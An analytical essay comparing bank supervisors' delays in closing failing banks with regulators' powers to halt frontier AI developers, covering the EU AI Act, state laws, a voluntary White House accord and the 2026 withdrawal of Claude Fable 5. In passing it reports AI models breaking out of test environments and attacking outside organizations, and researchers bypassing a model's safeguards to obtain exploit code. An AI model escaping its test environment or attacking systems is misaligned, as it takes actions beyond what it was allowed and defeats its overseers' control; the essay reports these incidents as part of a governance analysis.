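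A lower loss per failure therefore need not mean a lower total cost. Suppose a lenient supervisor with 100 equal banks closes 2 of them, and the insurance fund loses 27 percent of the assets of each. A strict supervisor closes 5, and the fund loses 18 percent on each. The fund loses 54 percent of one bank's assets under the lenient supervisor and 90 percent under the strict one. Strictness costs less only if later failures among the 3 banks that the lenient supervisor spared cost the fund more than another 36 percent of one bank's assets. Correia and colleagues say they cannot judge whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall.

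The fall in lending is a drawback of strict supervision, but perhaps not all of it was a loss. A lenient supervisor may let a bank keep lending to borrowers who cannot repay, to make its old loans look sound. Ending such loans frees money for better uses. Correia and colleagues think useful credit shrank too, because lending fell in every category and banks under strict supervision cut about 3 percent of their branches. They found no detectable difference in lending by the end of 2018.

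Other research points to benefits that would not appear in the insurance fund's accounts. Correia and colleagues cite Granja and Leuz (2024), who studied thrifts that got a new supervisor when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. The new supervisor pushed managers to correct poor practices, and lending increased. Correia and colleagues also cite studies that linked forbearance to lower productivity after the Japanese and European banking crises.

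### The cost of closing late

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014, at an estimated cost of $49.8 billion. They compared the actual closures with a hypothetical regime that would have closed the banks without the delay, and calculated that waiting could have accounted for as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent, of that cost.

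Cole and White want supervisors to make banks write down bad loans sooner, or to use a capital ratio that penalizes such loans. Suppose a bank reports assets of 105 and deposits of 100, but borrowers have stopped paying on loans of 12. A ratio that deducted half the value of those loans would reduce the bank's capital from 5 to minus 1, and the supervisor would have grounds to act before the bank admitted any loss.

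The $18.5 billion figure is an upper estimate, and the true cost may have been lower. Cole and White counted only banks that closed, which leaves out any that recovered because supervisors gave them time. Kane and Yu had raised the same objection to an early estimate for the thrifts. Closing banks earlier might also have brought lower prices. Correia and colleagues note that failed banks attracted two to three times as many bidders in 2012–2014 as in 2009–2011. Their own calculation gives a smaller effect, 3.2 points or about 15 percent of the typical loss, but it covers a different group of banks and a delay of about 14 months.

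Some of the cost of bank failures may come from how the FDIC resolves them rather than from delay. In *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, Ohlrogge (2025) shows that uninsured depositors normally lost money in bank failures until 2008 and have rarely done so since. Ohlrogge estimates that the FDIC's costs rose by at least $45 billion over fifteen years as protecting these depositors became common, and that only $4 billion of the increase went to them. If resolution has become this much more expensive, an estimate of the cost of delay has to separate that expense from the losses that built up while the banks stayed open.

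Taken together, the estimates make it likely that delay after 2007 cost the insurance fund billions of dollars. They don't support a precise figure, and they leave out any contagion the delay may have prevented.

### Small banks and giants

The evidence is strongest for politics as a cause of delay, because election dates don't depend on a bank's condition. The next strongest evidence is for a shortage of money, based on Brown and Dinç's results on budget deficits and Gallemore's on the later part of the crisis. No study here isolates the effect of officials wanting to protect their careers or reputations. That motive could explain why officials were reluctant to close even the smallest banks and wanted to push costs into the future, but so could political pressure.

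The evidence for contagion is thin. One direct test found none, and Gallemore's results on connected banks offer some indirect support. But most of these studies covered cases where contagion was least likely. Correia and colleagues' experiment excludes banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while WaMu had about thirty times that amount and Citigroup about two hundred times. The failures in Cole and White's study cost the FDIC an average of about $115 million each, compared with $10.7 billion for IndyMac.

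The comparison with leading AI developers depends on the largest banks, which fail too rarely for statistical analysis. Researchers also cannot assign similar banks of that size to different examiners and compare the results. Brown and Dinç come closest to statistical evidence because they followed each country's largest banks, and they found governments especially reluctant to act against the top three. That reluctance could come from fear of contagion or from the political influence of large banks and their employees, and their data cannot separate the two. For Citigroup and Credit Suisse, the only evidence is the record of what officials did and the reasons they gave.

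## Did the laws written to prevent delay work?

In April 1991 Congress's auditor, the GAO, looked at 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision had not raised the bank's capital or corrected the cause of the shortage. The GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) also found that the three federal bank regulators had wide discretion over how to respond and that all preferred to work informally with banks. That December, Congress took away some of that discretion.

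### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories by capital and sets duties for each. The table shows the main limits in the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule for national banks, as it stood in June 2026. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which safer assets, such as government bonds, count at less than full value. A bank that falls below the minimum on any one measure is undercapitalized.

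| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payouts to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Brokered deposits only with the FDIC's permission |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A recovery plan within 45 days, limits on growth, approval needed for new branches and businesses |
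| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Forced share sales, a merger, new managers or other measures, and approval needed for executives' bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalized | No separate limit | 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, with exceptions |

The bank with assets of 105 and deposits of 100 has a capital ratio of 4.8 percent, so it is adequately capitalized if it passes the other tests. Writing off loans of 1 makes it undercapitalized, writing off 2 makes it significantly undercapitalized, and writing off 3 leaves capital of 2 against assets of 102, just below the 2 percent threshold. If the supervisor closes the bank then, and the assets are worth their book value, they cover the deposits and the insurance fund loses nothing.

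The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets the timetable for closure. Once a bank reaches the 2 percent line, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator. The supervisor can take a different action if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor explains in writing why that action would better limit the insurance fund's long-term loss. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new one. If the bank is still below the line on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached the line, the supervisor must appoint a receiver.

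A bank can therefore stay open below the line for roughly a year. To stay open longer, it must be solvent, be profitable or improving, follow its recovery plan and reduce its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervising agency and the FDIC must both certify that they do not expect it to fail. The officials Kane described, who hoped that losses would come to light under somebody else, would have had good reason not to sign.

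Above the 2 percent line, the supervisor has more choice. It must take at least one measure from a long list against a significantly undercapitalized bank. By default, it must order a share sale or merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest paid on deposits, but it can skip any of these if it finds that the measure would not help. It can also treat an unsound bank as one category lower, though not if that would put the bank in the lowest category. The law requires very little of the supervisor when a bank meets the capital minimum.

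### The review after a costly failure

The same law requires an investigation when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must explain why the loss was so large, assess the supervision and recommend improvements. The report is due within six months of the loss becoming apparent, and the agency must release it to anyone who asks, with few deletions. Congress originally set the threshold at $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater, and raised it temporarily to $200 million during the wave of failures in 2010 and 2011.

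The review of IndyMac made public the argument inside the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) over whether to issue a formal order. Kane had wanted officials who hid their own poor performance to be exposed in this way, but he had also wanted them penalized, and the law provides no penalties. The law also requires a review only in limited cases. WaMu's failure cost the insurance fund nothing, so no review was required, although two inspectors general wrote one anyway.

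### The test after 2007

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the financial crisis was the law's first serious test. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, concluded that supervisors had generally done what the law required. They promptly closed the 117 institutions that reached the 2 percent line. The typical failed bank reported capital of 1.76 percent of its assets one quarter before failure, compared with minus 1.03 percent between 1980 and 1994. Supervisors were therefore closing banks earlier in their decline, at least as measured by the banks' own books.

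Many economists had expected the law to reduce losses sharply or eliminate them. Instead, failed commercial banks cost the insurance fund about 25 percent of their assets between 2006 and 2010, compared with 11 percent between 1980 and 1994. The loss rate for thrifts hardly changed. FDIC officials warned that the later figures were still estimates. Comparing the two crises also can't show what the law achieved, because property values may have fallen further in one than in the other.

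Losses stayed high because banks' books overstated the value of their assets. Advisers who valued the assets of 190 failed banks for an immediate sale put them at a median of 36 percent below book value. At that discount, a bank reporting assets of 102 and deposits of 100 has assets worth about 65. The FDIC usually avoided immediate sales by promising to share future losses with the buyer, but a 2 percent capital cushion still could not absorb losses anywhere near that size.

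GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reached a similar conclusion from a slightly longer period. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the minimum capital level and 270 of them failed, every one at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the minimum. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for the 270 banks and 29.1 percent for the 25. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

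Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 were under a prompt corrective action order beforehand. GAO's figures imply more than 90 percent, but GAO counted every bank that fell into the lower capital categories, which brings some restrictions automatically, while Correia and colleagues counted public enforcement orders. They suggest that supervisors often have no time to issue an order because many banks become critically undercapitalized only just before they fail.

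The inspectors general's figures support this explanation. In 120 failures, examiners had rated the bank 4 or 5 a median of 275 days before it failed, but the bank had become undercapitalized only 107 days before. The law generally allows a bank 45 days to submit a recovery plan and its supervisor 60 days to decide on it, so the process could take 105 days and end just two days before a typical bank failed.

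A bank's capital level is a late sign of trouble. According to the head of the OCC, nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 were comfortably above the well-capitalized level a year before they failed. GAO found that bad loans, weak earnings and a shortage of assets that could be sold quickly all gave earlier warning, and recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on such measures.

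Such triggers would also apply to more banks that survive. Of the 1,122 banks that supervisors rated 4 or 5 between January 2006 and March 2010, 61 percent never became undercapitalized. Some probably recovered because supervisors intervened, since nearly all of those in the inspectors general's sample were under formal orders. Others might have recovered anyway, and a rule requiring harsh measures against all of them could have done unnecessary damage.

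### Rules for the largest banks

Prompt corrective action did little about the problem officials faced with Citigroup, because a deadline for closing a bank does not make the closure less dangerous. In the worked example, a deadline does not reduce C, the harm a closure does to the rest of the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and new international standards tried to reduce that harm directly.

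One remedy was to identify dangerous firms in advance. The largest banks had to hold extra capital, and a new committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, could place other financial firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. GE Capital sold most of its business and shed the designation, which left the system with one fewer dangerous firm. MetLife overturned its designation in court in 2016, and the council released the last of the four firms in 2018.

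Stress tests address the lag in reported capital. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and sets its capital requirement accordingly, so the bank must hold capital against losses it has not yet reported. The test protects only against the dangers it includes. Rising interest rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank, but the tests at the time modeled recessions in which rates fell, and the bank would not have faced the full test until 2024 in any case.

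Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without wider damage. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC find a plan inadequate, they can restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan was also inadequate, they barred it from setting up foreign units or buying non-bank businesses until it fixed the faults the following year. Regulators used this power against a very large bank, but they did so over an inadequate plan and in calm conditions.

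The last remedy makes creditors bear losses. Suppose a bank with assets of 105 has deposits of 90, long-term bonds of 10 and capital of 5. If its assets fall to 95, the owners lose everything and the authorities convert the bonds into shares. The bondholders lose half their money and now own a bank with capital of 5. The depositors lose nothing, the government pays nothing and the bank can stay open. If everyone believes the authorities will do this, officials have less reason to delay, and bondholders have a reason to watch the bank's risks.

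The failures of 2023 gave little reason to believe that authorities would carry out resolution plans for the largest banks. Credit Suisse, the only bank on the international list of systemically important banks to collapse that year, had a resolution plan and bonds that could be converted into shares. The Swiss authorities instead chose a merger with public support. They wiped out about 16 billion francs of one class of bonds, but shareholders, who should normally lose everything first, received 3 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, appealed.

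The American authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature but protected their uninsured depositors. Both banks were too small for the requirement to hold convertible bonds. American officials have therefore never had to show whether they would impose losses on creditors at one of the largest banks.

### Looser supervision in 2025 and 2026

US regulators then raised the threshold for criticizing a bank. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal criticisms, called "matters requiring attention", largely to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, and in 2026 they adopted a joint rule on the subject. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners similar instructions in late 2025 and planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

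Supporters of the new policies, including Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argue that examiners had spent too much effort on paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for this argument, since its 31 open findings did not stop its fairly simple bet on interest rates. Opponents argue that poor management precedes financial damage. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop the policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

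The evidence from the last crisis mostly favors the opponents. The inspectors general read examiners' memoranda on 111 banks that became undercapitalized. Examiners had cited poor loans in 98 percent of cases, management in 87 percent, and capital in only 40 percent. They also said a bank's apparent financial strength limited what they could do about its risks. A requirement to show likely financial harm could make that problem worse, though much will depend on how readily examiners may infer future harm from bad management. The requirement does not affect the five capital categories, but these mostly matter in a bank's last few months. Before then, the outcome depends on whether examiners are willing and able to object.

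Regulators also loosened a capital test for the biggest banks. To count as well capitalized, the main banking subsidiaries of the eight largest US groups had needed capital of at least 6 percent of a broad measure of their assets and other exposures. In December 2025, regulators published a change that removed this test from the prompt corrective action categories and replaced it with a lower requirement. Supporters said the old test discouraged banks from trading government bonds because it required as much capital for them as for any other asset. Critics objected that the change would let these subsidiaries operate with over $200 billion less capital.

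The Federal Reserve proposed in October 2025 to publish its stress-test models and invite comments on the scenarios. Banks had complained that a secret test made their capital requirements unpredictable and hard to challenge. The objection to publishing the models is that banks could then choose assets whose risks the models underestimate.

The rules for designating non-bank firms have changed direction repeatedly. In 2019 the oversight council said it would first try to regulate risky activities across an industry, and would designate a firm only if the benefits justified the costs. It dropped these conditions in 2023. Mehta (2026) reports in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the 2023 changes, and takes this as a sign that even mature designation systems depend on political cycles. The case for the conditions is that designation is expensive for a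 firm and can put it at a disadvantage to similar competitors, but the conditions can also cause delay. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, warned in 2023 that a designation under the 2019 approach could take six years.

### What the rules changed and how delay survived

The 1991 law seems to have helped most when officials wanted to act but faced pressure not to. Regulators told GAO that the law gave state supervisors, who often faced significant pressure to forbear, the authority and a set of steps for closing a bank. Few of those supervisors had closed a bank since the 1980s. The 90-day deadline also gave the FDIC and possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids.

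Banks may also hold more capital than they otherwise would, to stay well clear of the limits. Studies of failed banks would miss this benefit, so the loss figures after 2007 could understate the law's usefulness. Kang and colleagues' finding that regulators' biases had disappeared by 2008 is also consistent with the law having worked, though the biases may instead have disappeared because the agencies examined their own conduct.

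Supervisors still delayed, mainly in the period before the law applied. A supervisor who doesn't press for write-downs can truthfully say that the law required nothing. IndyMac stayed above a limit by backdating capital with its supervisor's approval. At the largest banks, officials did not need to evade the deadline, because a rescue or an arranged merger could come first.

The 1991 law also told regulators to set standards for lending, management, growth and pay, so that they could act while a bank still looked healthy. Regulators struggled to agree on the standards, and banks complained about the burden. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for numerical limits, which left broad principles that supervisors could choose whether to enforce. Between January 2006 and March 2010 the OCC used its power to enforce them against 21 institutions, and the other agencies rarely used theirs. Supervisors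 said that other enforcement tools were quicker and more flexible.

In 2011 the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve suggested restoring firm limits, starting with one on how fast a bank could grow. Regulators worried that banks would quickly find ways around such limits. That December the Financial Stability Oversight Council sent Congress a report describing further changes regulators could consider, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). Fifteen years later, the OCC's mandatory triggers still depend only on capital.

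## Who could halt a leading AI developer today, and has anyone done it?

A regulator's failure to stop a leading AI developer counts as forbearance only if the regulator has the power to stop it. As of December 2026, the European Union has the power to take AI models off its market but has not used it. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them worldwide for more than two weeks.

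### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), and its AI Office began doing so on August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

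The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the power to halt, letting the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

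Article 93 covers new releases and models already in use, but only on the EU market. It does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run or a company's other development work. It also sets no point at which the Commission must act. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk to the EU as a whole only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission free to act early or to wait.

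The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A binding commitment is stronger than the non-binding agreements that Home State's managers ignored in Ohio, but the dialogue could also give officials a respectable reason to postpone a decision.

The first test came before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 reported.

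On July 31 European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

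Four months of questioning is short by the standards of bank supervision, and the Commission has published no finding that would justify withdrawing either company's models. Its evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, the thrift supervisor OTS at times had 40 examiners at IndyMac alone.

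The law also may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if they are right, withdrawing a model from sale would be an odd remedy for an escape from a test environment, because the company could keep testing its next model.

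### American state laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

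None of these provisions lets a state official stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a model. An attorney general might ask a court for an injunction under ordinary consumer-protection law, but would have to argue that the danger counts as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The reports and audits could still give other authorities evidence.

Much will depend on which incidents companies think they must report. The Institute for Security and Technology compared the phrase "critical safety incident" in a proposed federal framework with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still unsettled.

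### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

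The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives nobody the power to halt anything. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord mentions no penalty for violations and that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

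The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

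### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Three months before the accord, the same administration had forced a leading developer to withdraw a deployed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, both built on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

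| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department issued it under export controls meant to protect national security, Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

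CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. The government's narrower order therefore forced a worldwide withdrawal in practice. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

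The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so the fullest explanation comes from Anthropic, the company the government restricted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

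Anthropic says it tested other models on the same tasks and that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from abilities they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

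There is still a case for the order, because officials may not have known on June 12 how far the bypass reached. If it had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with an account would have had a powerful hacking tool. Officials could also lift a precautionary order once they knew more. But Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the launch, and officials could have used that period to decide what kind of failure would justify a withdrawal.

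Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first. On June 26 the government cleared it for more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Restoring it first makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the technology.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government faster warnings about misuse, computing power for government tests, and earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

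Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet no statute required government approval for a new model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the lack of a set approval process the main lesson of the episode. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

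The episode counts against any simple prediction that governments will be too timid to halt a leading developer. The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, whereas OTS took about five months after downgrading IndyMac to obtain even an unenforceable agreement. But withdrawing a three-day-old model is much easier than closing a bank. Customers had little time to become dependent on Fable 5 and could fall back on older Claude models, and the company stayed in business.

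Export controls are also a poor tool for halting a dangerous model. They restrict access by foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using either model in research or from training a more capable successor. Restricting access by nationality would also do little to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control.

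Anthropic complied but disagreed that a narrow bypass should justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. It still supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether, by its own rules, the government overreacted in June or was too lenient afterwards.

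### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The administration had already taken a different kind of action against Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in military contracts. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

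Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

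Anthropic could still train models and sell them to other customers after the designation, so it was not a halt. The government objected to limits Anthropic wanted to place on how its models were used, not to the release of a model that was too dangerous. The case shows that officials will accept a damaging public fight with a leading developer when they care enough about the issue. It also makes the Fable 5 order harder to interpret, because officials already in a dispute with Anthropic may have been more willing to act against it than against a company they had good relations with.

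### Data-protection orders

Under EU data-protection law, European privacy regulators can ban a company from processing personal data, a power they had years before the AI Act. Italy's regulator, the Garante, used it against OpenAI at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

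The regulator soon published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after about four weeks. The regulator continued to investigate the harder question of whether OpenAI had collected its training data lawfully.

In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The companies behind DeepSeek had responded to its questions by claiming they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. A regulator has much less leverage over a developer with no local business to protect.

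South Korea's experience with DeepSeek was closer to the ChatGPT case. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices. Existing users could keep using the app in the meantime, so the suspension disrupted them less than Italy's order had disrupted ChatGPT users.

These cases show that a regulator can interrupt a popular AI service in one country and let it resume after specific fixes. They provide little evidence about whether a regulator would stop a model worldwide, or keep it off the market when nobody knew how to make it safe.

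### Where inaction would be forbearance

Whether an authority is forbearing depends on what it could lawfully have stopped, and for what reason.

| Authority | What it can stop | What its inaction would be |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The release or continued sale of a model in the EU | Forbearance, if its own findings justified a withdrawal |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nothing under their AI laws, though they can enforce reporting and other duties | Absence of a power to halt |
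| US federal government | Foreigners' access to a model, through export controls | Forbearance if foreign access is the danger, otherwise mostly absence of a power |
| Data-protection regulators in the EU | A service that processes personal data unlawfully | Forbearance over privacy faults, absence of a power over other dangers |

The Commission is the only one of these authorities with a power designed for unsafe AI models, so forbearance in the banking sense is most likely to appear there. There is no clear case of it yet. The Commission is still gathering evidence, and its lawyers may have real doubts about the research exemption. If an evaluation found a serious risk and the Commission then held repeated rounds of dialogue without getting the risk reduced, its position would resemble OTS's at Washington Mutual.

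The American federal case is less clear. In June, researchers found a bypass, which led to a compulsory order within days. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments, with some breaking into other organizations' systems. Basu describes the accord, which relies on self-regulation, as Washington's response. These incidents seem more serious than the bypass, but export controls would have suited them poorly because the danger did not come from foreign customers.

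Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government also kept some of its expectations for AI developers private. As with confidential bank ratings, outsiders cannot see these expectations, so they cannot tell whether officials are declining to apply them.

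## Would fear of the fallout deter AI regulators as it deters bank supervisors?

A regulator would have more to fear from halting a model that had been in use for a year than the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, which had been out for three days. Some of the harm could spread as it does from a failed bank, through unpaid debts, falling prices and doubts about similar firms. A halt could also cut off a service that people need. That danger is smaller in banking, because another bank usually takes over a failed bank's deposits, so customers can go on paying their bills.

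### Dependence on one developer

*Systemically Important Technology* points out that a technology company's importance depends partly on what others have built on it. Uber and Lyft, for instance, got started using Google's maps. Many companies similarly sell products that send requests to a developer's AI model and pass the answers on to customers. If a regulator withdraws the model, those products stop working unless the companies have a substitute ready.

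A regulator's order to halt an AI model could disrupt public agencies too. Frazier, a law professor, warned in The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* that essential government services were adopting new models quickly without knowing whether they would work as intended. He wanted the government to avoid relying too heavily on any one model, and public service providers to keep emergency procedures that work without AI. He was worried about flawed models and developers in financial trouble, but the same precautions would help if a regulator ordered a halt.

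Financial firms may come to depend on the same AI models without planning to. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, warned in November 2026 that heavier reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behavior, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He was concerned that traders might use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) explains. If many did, an order against one model would take the same tool from many firms on the same day.

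Cyber defenders are the hardest case, because withdrawing a model from them doesn't stop attackers who use other tools. That may be one reason officials restored selected US organizations' access to Mythos 5 before restoring public access to Fable 5, though they may simply have trusted those organizations more.

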